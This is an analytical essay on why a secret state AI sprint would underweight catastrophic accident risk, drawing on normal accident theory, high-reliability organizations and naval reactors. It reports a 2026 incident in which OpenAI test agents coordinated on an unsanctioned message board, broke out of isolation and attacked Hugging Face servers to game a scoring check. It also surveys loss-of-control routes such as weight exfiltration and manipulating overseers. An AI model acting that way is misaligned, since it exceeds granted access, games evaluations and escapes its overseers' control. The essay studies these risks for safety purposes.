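# Why Crash Programs Underweight the Risk of Catastrophic Accidents: The Case of a Secret National AI Sprint

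## Crash programs and the claim about catastrophic risk

A crash program is a project whose leaders accept extra cost and risk to finish as early as possible, usually because they think a rival is close. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and which The Washington Times (2024) described as a secret "crash project". Since 2024, officials and commentators in the United States have discussed a similar program for artificial intelligence. A national AI sprint is a hypothetical crash program, secret and directed by the state, to build AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. The claim is that the way crash programs ordinarily work would lead the people in charge to give too little weight to the worst dangers, even if none of them were reckless.

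The worst dangers of a crash program are catastrophic accidents, meaning unintended and irreversible events whose harm reaches far beyond the program. The escape of a pathogen that starts a pandemic would qualify, but an explosion that kills only a laboratory's staff would not. In AI, the accident that worries people most is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. An agent that ignores instructions until an engineer cuts its access has misbehaved, but its operators have kept control. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes several ways operators could lose control. A system could copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside computers, speed up AI research until humans can no longer monitor it, or manipulate the people who oversee it. All of this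 could happen before training ends, and she expects that losing control of systems more powerful than humans would be irreversible and probably catastrophic.

### What governments have proposed and launched

The most prominent proposal for a sprint appeared in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for national security. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. They asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a "DX" rating, which puts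 a project's orders ahead of others in suppliers' queues. All 12 commissioners approved the report as a whole. The recommendation contains no provision on secrecy or safety, so the secrecy in the idea of a sprint comes from the Manhattan Project model.

A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and borrowed the comparison. His executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The content is quite different. Trump directed the Energy Department to build a computing platform where researchers can train scientific models on federal data and use AI agents to test hypotheses, and to list at least 20 challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American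 Science and Innovation* (2025) says the aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research. According to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, the department had picked 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications by July 2026, and universities lead 168 of them.

This is a public science program, with some classified parts. In his order, Trump asked for a yearly report on the platform's status, users, scientific results, partnerships and needs, but not on accidents or safety. That omission may be harmless for a science program. But if the leaders of a sprint copied the template, they would hear about progress every year and have no scheduled report on dangers.

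American terminology has become confusing since then. Trump ordered the government in September 2026 to stop using the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and official names now contain "Super Intelligence" instead. The Super Intelligence Force he announced in October is therefore a task force on AI policy and does not build anything. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him as saying it will coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) it will consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies. It has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026),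 in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders agreed to commission a study of AI risk, are setting up a system for labs to report breaches and other failures, and discussed no new rules at their first official meeting.

The administration writes of the race on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, "We intend to win it." An amendment that the House Rules Committee posted in June 2026 would have the Pentagon's AI office monitor the progress of China and other adversaries toward AGI. But no secret state project to build AGI has come to light as of December 2026. That is weak evidence that none exists, since a well-kept secret would not have come to light either.

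The nearest known case is a Chinese chip program. *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a Reuters story published by the Daily Sabah, describes a hidden laboratory in Shenzhen where former engineers of the Dutch company ASML built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced semiconductors. Recruits received identity cards under false names, and Huawei, which coordinates the program, kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. The case is no guide to catastrophic risk, because a failure there would threaten nobody outside the building, but it does make it hard to argue that a modern state could not run a large technical crash program in secret.

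### Three ways to give a risk too little weight

Underweighting a risk means giving it less weight in a decision than the evidence and the full harm warrant. Estimating the probability too low is the form people often focus on, but there are two others. A hypothetical example shows how they differ.

Suppose that finishing early is worth 50 units of benefit and that a catastrophe would cost 1,000, counting everyone it would hurt. Going ahead makes sense only if the expected harm, the probability *p* times the cost, is smaller than the benefit:

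*p* × 1,000 < 50, so *p* < 5%.

Suppose also that the true probability is 10%. The expected harm is 100, twice the benefit, so the program should stop. Its leaders will go ahead anyway if they estimate the probability at 2%. They will also go ahead with an accurate estimate if they count only 400 of the 1,000 units of harm, perhaps because the other 600 would fall on foreigners or later generations. The highest risk they would accept is then 50/400, or 12.5%. And they will go ahead if they count all the harm but believe speed is worth 150 instead of 50, which raises the limit to 15%.

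| What the leaders get wrong | Probability they assume | Harm they count | Value they put on speed | Highest risk they would accept | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | Stop |
| The probability | 2% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | Go ahead |
| Harm to outsiders | 10% | 400 | 50 | 12.5% | Go ahead |
| The value of speed | 10% | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | Go ahead |
| A little of each | 7% | 800 | 60 | 7.5% | Go ahead |

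The last row may be the most realistic. None of its three errors would change the decision alone, and neither would any two of them together. All three do. A reviewer who checked each figure separately might find every one of them defensible. (The arithmetic assumes that the benefit of speed arrives even if the catastrophe does. If the catastrophe wiped out the benefit too, the correct limit would fall slightly, to about 4.8%.)

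The errors call for different remedies. Better testing helps when leaders underestimate the risk, but not when they know it is 10% and leave out most of the harm. In that case, somebody has to make them count the harm, through law or through pressure from the people who would suffer it. The value of speed depends mostly on what rivals are doing, which is a question for intelligence agencies. Defenders of a sprint have their best reply on this point. If a rival really were about to finish and would use the result badly, 150 could be the right value for speed, and going ahead at a 10% risk would not be underweighting it. A state that considers leaving an AI treaty in order to race faces the same uncertainty about the value of speed.

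In a real case, nobody knows the true risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Anthropic, a leading AI company, as acknowledging that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. With a range that wide, the argument is mostly about how a program arrives at its estimate, because critics cannot prove that it underweights the risk by comparing the estimate with the true figure.

### The argument and what would count against it

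In outline, it runs:

1. The technology is hazardous, and the people who build it understand it poorly.
2. Haste removes slack, the spare time and resources with which people catch mistakes.
3. Secrecy removes correction by outsiders.
4. People who object lose influence.
5. People who remain overrate their knowledge and their control.
6. So the program's leaders underweight the risk of a catastrophic accident.

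Premise 1 matters most. If it is false, there is little risk to underweight, whereas premises 2 to 5 all support the same conclusion, so the argument could survive the loss of one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that control would look easier than many fear if developers found cures for deception and reward hacking (when a model games the measure its trainers use to judge success), and those cures kept working as models grew. Continued trouble with either would be evidence against this. Stan reports that the first case before the Super Intelligence Force was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That is far from loss of control, but it is a small piece of evidence that developers do not fully foresee what their models will do.

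Evidence against premise 2 would be hurried projects that had no more serious accidents than slow projects in the same field. Accident researchers disagree about whether good organization can achieve this. Money can also make up for some of the lost slack. A sprint with a DX rating would get top priority for chips and equipment, so its staff might have plenty of everything except time. Those resources would help with repairs and duplicate systems, but not with a slow test whose result arrives after the decision.

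Premise 3 would fail if reviewers with security clearances and independent careers had regularly found serious hazards inside secret programs and forced changes. Secrecy does not always keep bad news from the top, so a simple version of the premise that says it does is already false. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a channel that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. But CRITIC carries warnings about foreign threats, and a faster channel does not solve the problem that a report of danger in the government's own project is much less welcome.

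The same author proposes arrangements that would weaken premise 4, at least on paper. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. A dissent channel would have to resolve complaints, not merely record them, and a surrogate would speak for the complainant to protect their anonymity. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. Evidence that such powers work would be a case in which people used them when doing so threatened a deadline, prevailed, and kept their standing afterward. No sprint exists, so the evidence has to come from other hazardous programs and from the AI companies.

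The natural way to test premise 5 is to record the builders' forecasts of failure and score them later. If the forecasts turned out too high about as often as too low, the premise would be wrong. The Shenzhen project offers faint evidence against the premise. The Chinese government set 2028 as the goal for working chips, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic, so those insiders, at least, did not overrate their progress. This evidence is about dates rather than dangers, and a goal is not a forecast. Still, it suggests that overconfidence may be worse among the leaders, who make the decision, than among the engineers.

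Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion may not follow. Premises 3, 4 and 5 mainly explain why an estimate of the accident risk would be too low. Secrecy also helps explain why leaders would leave out harm to outsiders, since people who do not know about a program cannot complain about it. The premises give much less reason to think that leaders would overestimate the value of speed. That requires a further claim that people in a race overrate the prize or the rival. Officials who expect blame for an accident can also exaggerate its likelihood, and if they did so enough, the errors might cancel.

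### The dispute over the Manhattan Project analogy

Gibbons (2026) raises a different objection in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, arguing that the whole comparison with nuclear weapons is steering AI policy off course. She notes how common such analogies have become. Besides the commission's recommendation, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and people who want international rules look to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for lessons. She stresses, among other differences, that a president who launches nuclear weapons kills people directly and within the hour, whereas the harm from a model released by the head of an AI company comes later, when other people use it maliciously. She still finds the comparison useful as a reminder of how dangerous it is to give one person enormous responsibility.

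The difference she stresses weakens the argument about sprints less than it might seem to, because a secret program would not release its model to the public, and the accident in question would begin inside the program, possibly during training. In this respect, a sprint would be more like a weapons laboratory than today's AI companies are.

Other parts of the argument depend on the analogy to different degrees. Premises 2, 4 and 5 are claims about organizations in general, so researchers can test them on spacecraft or chemical plants without relying on the nuclear case. Premise 1 needs evidence about AI itself, because the danger of a warhead is no evidence about the danger of a model. Premise 3 depends most on the nuclear record, because the best-documented secret programs with catastrophic hazards are nuclear. Outside correction might be harder in AI than it was for bombs, because reviewers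 could check bomb designers' calculations against a physical theory, and AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting how a trained model will behave. But it might also be easier, because developers can test a model millions of times, which nobody can do with a bomb.

Commentators also use the analogy when they argue about ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to oligarchs. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every major technological revolution has brought calls for sweeping political control. If Ackerman is right that AI is such a weapon, the state would have a reason to hold it, but might still misjudge the chance of an accident.

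The analogy probably matters most for the value of speed. A bomb either works or it does not, and in 1945 only one country had it, so anyone who thinks of AI in those terms will tend to imagine a clear endpoint and a decisive advantage for whoever reaches it first. If AI improves by degrees and rivals catch up within months, being first is worth much less. In the invented example, its value is 50 rather than 150. Someone who distrusts the analogy therefore has an extra reason to suspect that the leaders of a sprint would underweight the risk.

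## Normal accident theory and a rushed AI program

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that even good organization cannot make some hazardous technologies safe. In his view, these systems will sooner or later have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them, because small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If an AI sprint were such a system, its leaders could check every part of it and still underestimate the danger.

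Perrow called these events normal accidents, or system accidents. They are rare, but they are normal in the sense that they follow from the design of the system. In *Accidents, Normal*, his later summary of the theory, he distinguishes them from component failure accidents, which are much more common. In a component failure accident, a part breaks or a person makes a mistake, and the consequences are easy to understand. Better equipment, training and management can prevent component failures, but Perrow thinks these measures cannot rule out normal accidents. He therefore wants society to abandon, shrink or redesign the systems in which a normal accident could kill hundreds of people.

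### How small failures combined at Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. It went roughly like this:

1. Just after 4:00 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into an air line through a faulty valve. The same kind of leak had occurred at least twice before.
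2. Emergency pumps started, but two closed valves blocked their water. Workers had probably left them closed after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and the operators missed the other.
3. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to let some of it out, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. Both worked as designed, but a reactor that has shut down still produces heat and needs cooling.
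4. The relief valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident. It stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only what signal the valve had received, not its position.
5. Steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water into the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure. Its gauge showed a rising level, and no instrument measured the water around the core directly. The operators concluded that there was too much water. Their training had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill up completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling the reactor.
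6. Water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a backup valve. About half of the core melted.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says the radiation that escaped had no detectable effect on anyone's health. Perrow counts four main failures and thinks the operators would have handled any one of them easily. But together, the failures hid one another. The operators had other clues, such as a hot drain pipe below the relief valve, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and they were used to high temperature readings. More than 100 alarms also went off within minutes.

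In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. Their reactor was running at about 9% of capacity, and they found the fault before it did any damage. Perrow writes in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, urged the company to warn its other customers, but their memo stalled in the customer service division until after the second accident. Perrow thinks the company gave the memo a low priority, as it did many others, and that this looked wrong only in retrospect. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody could tell which of those events would recur as the next accident.

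### Complexity, coupling and the problem of command

Perrow sorts systems by two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways the operators did not plan and cannot see. Chemical plants often have it because they use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a problem can spread between stages that are not consecutive in production. The second is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow one another so quickly or rigidly that operators have no time to intervene. A system can have either property without the other.

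| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | A dam. Engineers understand why it fails, but cannot keep the failure from spreading. | A nuclear plant. Failures combine unexpectedly and spread before the operators understand them. |
| **Loose coupling** | An assembly line. Faults have predictable effects, and workers can stop the line. | A university. Decisions have unplanned effects, but staff can delay or reverse them. |

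Normal accidents belong in the upper right corner, and organizations there face a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling calls for central command, since events move fast and only the people at the top see the whole system. But complexity calls for decentralized judgment, because the people closest to the equipment are the ones who can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. Perrow doubts that one organization can supply both, and he found that risky systems usually erred toward centralization. In an AI project, an engineer reading one agent's log might notice something odd without knowing that 50 other agents are doing the same thing. A director might have the authority to stop all of them but never see the log. (Researchers who study high-reliability organizations think that some organizations do manage to combine the two.)

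Adding a safety device also adds another part that can fail or mislead. The panel light at Three Mile Island was itself an improvement, installed after an earlier failure of the same valve. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite a worse case. In 1966, at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. New procedures can also create danger. After Three Mile Island, operators were instructed to keep the emergency pumps running, and within months these instructions proved dangerous at another plant. Safety devices can still reduce risk, but any estimate of how much a device lowers risk should also subtract the risk it adds.

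### What comes from the technology and what comes from haste

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) classified the AI systems of the time as complex but loosely coupled, because developers rarely connected one model to another. They expected the coupling to tighten, and it has, now that developers run large teams of agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own.

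The complexity comes mostly from the technology. Developers cannot determine how a model will behave by inspecting its weights, and every agent they add can interact with all the others. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 agents and 719,400 for 1,200. Most of those pairs will never interact, but a reviewer cannot know in advance which will. A slow program would face the same problem if it used as many agents.

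Programs have more choice about whether to share infrastructure. When many agents use the same servers, passwords and software libraries, a problem in one place can spread to the rest. Every program shares some equipment to save money, but a sprint would share mostly to save time, because building separate systems takes months of skilled work.

When AI does the research, the risk comes from both the technology, which makes this kind of research possible, and haste, which affects how much of it people check. Models that write code, design training runs and grade other models can pass a flaw on to their successors. A model that reviews its own code may miss the same mistake twice. Perrow's list of the features of complex systems includes both feedback loops and "common-mode connections", where one fault disables several parts at once.

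A sprint's schedule lacks slack only because of haste. A training run can usually wait a few days, unlike a reactor core, which keeps producing heat whatever its operators decide. So the leaders would be creating much of the tight coupling themselves, and they could loosen it by requiring a person to approve important steps. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen for this purpose. The rest of the coupling comes from the speed of the AI agents, which can do a lot of damage while people are asleep.

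In Perrow's account, the purest normal accidents involve no production pressure (pressure to meet schedules or output targets), and nobody has done anything seriously wrong. But he adds that production pressure makes small failures more common, which gives them more chances to combine. Suppose an accident requires four independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The chance of all four is 1 in 160,000. If haste doubles the probability of each failure to 1 in 10, the chance of all four rises 16-fold, to 1 in 10,000. Leaders who know that each failure has become twice as likely may assume that the accident has too. Real failures are seldom independent, since one tired team can cause several. That makes the accident more likely to begin with, and means that haste multiplies the risk by less than 16, though probably still by more than two.

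### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without open internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, carried out for the independent evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

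The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The incident was not catastrophic, and it was not quite a loss of control, since OpenAI stopped the evaluation on July 20 and had shut down the model mainly responsible by July 25. But the attack had begun more than a week before OpenAI discovered it.

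Much of this looks like a normal accident. OpenAI had unintentionally included some impossible tasks in the test. The main model was unusually persistent, and the agents shared a service for downloading software packages, where they could also leave each other messages. None of these conditions was alarming by itself. A broken task usually just wastes some computing time, and customers pay for persistence. But agents with impossible tasks kept looking for another way to get a passing score, found the messages and started to cooperate. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages came from that group.

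The agents' purpose would also have been hard to foresee. They had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring system to check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool this check, which OpenAI had never implemented, as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish. The shared service also resembles the safety devices that worried Perrow. It existed partly to let agents get software without contacting public websites, but it became their main route to the internet.

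The argument that this was a plain failure rests on the warnings OpenAI received. In May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found agents on the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the same test and shared service, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after the service crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed on July 7. A new message board appeared the next day. The leaders in charge of incident response had not understood why the earlier one mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing these signals and failing to act on them.

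Perrow would probably reply that warnings are easy to recognize afterward, and OpenAI concedes only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. That defense is stronger for Babcock & Wilcox than for OpenAI, because the Davis-Besse accident happened at another company's plant, whereas OpenAI's June alarm came from its own test, 11 days before the new message board appeared. Judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless. But OpenAI had also neglected a standard precaution. Many of its research workloads used the same password-like credential for the shared service, although the company's own report includes limiting access among "core security fundamentals".

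The case fits normal accident theory least well on coupling. A normal accident leaves people no time to intervene, but OpenAI had weeks. Its staff intervened on July 5, then restarted the tests without understanding what had happened. Events moved much faster among the agents. More than 90% of the 533 that were active on the board when the attack began soon joined in.

So an unforeseen combination probably started the trouble, and ordinary failures let it continue. Some doubt remains, because METR's inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the account of them comes from OpenAI. Perrow distrusts investigators with a stake in the result. He observed that owners like to describe an accident as unique because nobody is then liable, and OpenAI's phrase "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" comes close to describing this one that way.

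The incident also differs from Three Mile Island in a way that makes AI look more dangerous. The failures at the reactor coincided by chance, but the agents were searching for weaknesses and telling one another what they found. Multiplying the probabilities of independent failures greatly underestimates the risk from agents like these, because a gap in the defenses only has to last long enough for an agent to find it, whether or not anything else fails at the same time.

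*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation commentary published nine days before the two reports, does not test Perrow's criteria. It takes a more optimistic view, arguing that society should welcome accidents like this one because they show people what to fix. In 1988 a graduate student's runaway program, the Morris worm, disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet, and the shock led to the creation of the first computer emergency response team. The argument is a good one for accidents that people can recover from, but it does not apply to catastrophic ones.

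### Objections to the theory

Critics complain that the theory is too loose to test. Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgment, with no scale for either property. In his 1981 article he still treated "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as the same thing, and Dulac and colleagues observe that tight coupling itself leads to complexity. No number of safe years can refute the claim that an accident will happen eventually. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, quote Shrivastava and colleagues as saying that inevitability is "immaterial for practical purposes", since the wait may be longer than the system's life. Perrow did make a dated prediction in 1981, when he expected about 16 more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. Three Mile Island remains the worst accident at a commercial plant in the country,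 but "near accident" is so vague that both his supporters and his critics could claim the record supports them.

These criticisms seem right about the word "inevitable", but the theory is still useful for working out where to look for trouble. The questions it suggests, such as which agents share a service and who can stop them all at once, are worth asking even if no accident is certain. The chance of an accident during a sprint depends on the agents' combined operating time rather than calendar time, which weakens the defense that a program lasting a few years may well finish before an accident happens. Perrow treated five years of the American nuclear industry as 400 years of operation because so many plants were running at once. Tens of thousands of agents build up operating experience, and chances for failure, much faster than that.

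Another difficulty is that Perrow himself concludes, in *Accidents, Normal*, that the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes and all four disasters were avoidable. His main example, Three Mile Island, is also open to dispute. An article from the American Nuclear Society lists omissions in the plant's design and argues that correcting just one of them would have prevented the accident. For instance, the maker of the relief valve had never learned that the valve needed to be able to close under accident conditions. Perrow could accept this, since preventing any one failure in a chain would stop the accident. It is hard to know beforehand which failure will matter, but telling the manufacturer about this requirement does not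 seem to need much foresight.

If most disasters are avoidable, normal accident theory explains fewer of them than its reputation suggests, but the case against a sprint is no weaker. Perrow gives three reasons organizations fail to prevent avoidable accidents: production pressure, investigations by interested parties, and the shifting of losses onto the public. A secret crash program would be prone to all three, and shifting losses onto the public is a way of underweighting a risk.

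Perrow's evidence on catastrophes is more encouraging for a sprint. After Bhopal, the American government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because a disaster on that scale also requires wind in the wrong direction, many people nearby and no warning. A sprint might likewise survive many failures, but its leaders could then mistake their luck for safety.

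Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies system safety, disagrees with Perrow about what can be done. She, Dulac and their colleagues call him needlessly pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra safeguards. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling, and these methods often make a system less complex. They also warn against confusing reliability with safety. They make this criticism mainly of research on high-reliability organizations, but they say in a footnote that Perrow concentrates on parts that fail, although accidents can also happen when every part works as intended.

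That correction makes the theory fit AI better. OpenAI's agents were not malfunctioning when they persisted, and a test of whether each agent kept working toward a high score would have shown them to be very reliable. The point about remedies is also persuasive, and Perrow concedes much of it by calling for redesign himself. OpenAI could have given each group of agents its own package service, or removed the impossible tasks. But Leveson and her coauthors acknowledge that designers choose complex, tightly coupled systems because such systems often do more and work more efficiently. The leaders of a sprint would have to give up some of that performance, and spend time on the redesign, while they believed a rival was catching up.

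## What high-reliability organizations do, and whether a sprint can do it

Some organizations run hazardous technology for decades with very few serious accidents, fewer than Perrow's theory suggests. Researchers call them high-reliability organizations. If good management explains their record, the leaders of a sprint could copy their methods, and the case against a sprint would be much weaker.

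The research began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, where Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts wanted to know why some organizations that could easily fail had not. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they chose to study the Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. They relied on long observation because they knew too little about these places to write a useful questionnaire.

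### What the researchers saw on the carriers

For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts followed two aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, through training and across the Pacific. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority, and the duty, to stop flights without asking anyone, although the researchers had expected a steep hierarchy that ran on formal orders. A sailor who stopped flights needlessly might be criticized but would not be punished. Officers planned the next day's flights by arguing with one another and appealed to a superior only when they could not agree.

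Landings show how the crew used redundancy. A plane stops by catching a cable with its hook. Four engines control the cables, and sailors must set each engine for that plane's weight and speed. A wrong setting can tear off the hook or let the plane roll into the sea. As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship listen for anything unusual as the crew makes the settings. By April 1987, the Enterprise had completed 250,000 landings, with about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew members thought the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years.

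The crews achieved this with little experience. Almost everyone on a carrier left within about 40 months, and Rochlin and colleagues thought the turnover helped, because people who are always teaching or learning a job are less likely to become complacent. That is encouraging for a sprint, which would have to hire many newcomers. But the carrier's newcomers learned from chief petty officers who had spent years in the same specialty, and nobody has spent years working with AI systems more capable than today's.

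The researchers also saw one ship whose training period the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise at sea, and they managed, but with visibly higher risks to people and equipment. The researchers warn that the Navy is a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit it is unready "until the situation is far into the red zone". Haste would probably matter more in a program that had to invent its routines than it did for this crew, which had decades of routines behind it.

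### The five habits

Weick and his colleagues later condensed such observations into five habits. Weick and Sutcliffe's article *Managing the Unexpected* recommends them to ordinary businesses too.

The first is preoccupation with failure, which means treating any small lapse as a possible sign of a larger problem and encouraging people to report it. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) gives the example of a sailor who received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded every aircraft on the ship.

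Reluctance to simplify means looking for evidence against the obvious explanation and asking people with different backgrounds to interpret an event. A fire in New Mexico in May 2000 shows what can go wrong without this habit. In his book *Managing the Unexpected* (2007), Weick describes how a crew lit a controlled fire to clear 300 acres near Los Alamos. The manager had rated the job's complexity on the wrong scale, which was posted on the internet, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed the error. The fire was therefore rated low to moderate in complexity instead of moderate to high, and the manager was not qualified to run a high-complexity fire. It burned 48,000 acres and destroyed 39 buildings at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

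Sensitivity to operations means paying close attention to what is happening now rather than what was planned. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) describes a small group that constantly checks whether a system's behavior follows from its known inputs or whether something else is affecting it. Commitment to resilience means preparing to recover from surprises, for example by teaching people several jobs and having them practice improvising. Deference to expertise means that in an emergency, the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

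A sprint could adopt all five habits on paper within a week, but people might not practice them, because each one takes time. The sailor's lost tool stopped flying for a day, and an engineer who reported a strange line in a log could stop a training run that the whole program was waiting for. There is also little evidence about what happens when an organization adopts the habits deliberately. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a forum post that draws on the book for lessons for AI labs, notes that the book recommends many changes without showing that anyone had tried them and succeeded.

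### The conditions behind the good records

The organizations that practiced these habits also had advantages that are harder to copy. Six stand out in the research and later commentary on it.

| Condition | Organizations with good records | A national AI sprint | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, well-understood technology | Staff knew almost everything technical about their work | Developers cannot predict in detail how a new model will behave | Absent |
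| Long practice | Carrier crews inherited decades of routines | Each new model would make some of the staff's experience obsolete | Absent |
| Frequent feedback | Crews made hundreds of settings a day and soon saw any mistake | Staff would get constant feedback on ordinary faults and almost none on loss of control | Partly met |
| Money for redundancy | Ships carried spare equipment and people to double-check | The program would have a large budget and priority for chips | Met |
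| Outside watchers | Regulators oversaw the nuclear plant, and the public noticed failures | Few outsiders would know that the program existed | Absent |
| Leaders who rank safety with output | Peacetime carriers could cancel flights | The program would exist to finish early | Absent |

The verdict on feedback matters most for underweighting. A team that fixes dozens of bugs a day gets plenty of evidence that it can handle bugs, but not that it can prevent a catastrophic accident. Feedback is also limited by the time people have to check it. Police in South Wales tried face recognition at 15 public events and got 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches. Dietterich argues that officers with time to check every alarm could use such a system, but an officer in a gunfight could not. The staff of a sprint might also lack that time, in which case a monitor that raises ten false alarms for every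 real one would not be useful to them.

Money is also less useful than the table suggests. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on one flight because mechanics had left the same small seals off each engine. Ten copies of one model checking a sprint's work could fail together too.

A government could change some of these verdicts. It could give security clearances to independent reviewers, and Congress could make the program's leaders answer for safety as well as progress. But spending more would not make the technology well understood, at least not quickly. The last row follows almost from the definition of a crash program, because a national AI project whose leaders gave safety equal weight might no longer be a sprint.

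### Rickover's reactors

The U.S. Navy's nuclear propulsion program is the strongest evidence that an urgent, secret program can be careful. Admiral Hyman Rickover, an engineer, led it for more than 30 years. His team went from design studies in the late 1940s to a working reactor on land in 1953 and the submarine Nautilus at sea in 1955. Around 1949, the program would have done badly on the same table, because the technology was new, nobody had practice with it, and the military wanted results.

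In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), delivered eight weeks after Three Mile Island, Rickover told Congress that naval reactors had run for more than 1,800 reactor-years without an accident. That record alone does not rule out a fairly high risk. If the true accident rate were 1 in 600 per reactor-year, the chance of seeing no accidents in 1,800 reactor-years would still be about 5%. At that rate, the 153 reactors he was then responsible for would have an accident about every four years. But the Navy has reported no reactor accident in the decades since, so luck is a poor explanation for the record.

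Rickover warned against looking for one secret to his success. He recalled an admiral with failing ships who asked for a copy of a single procedure, as if that would fix them. Still, a few elements of his approach seem to have mattered most.

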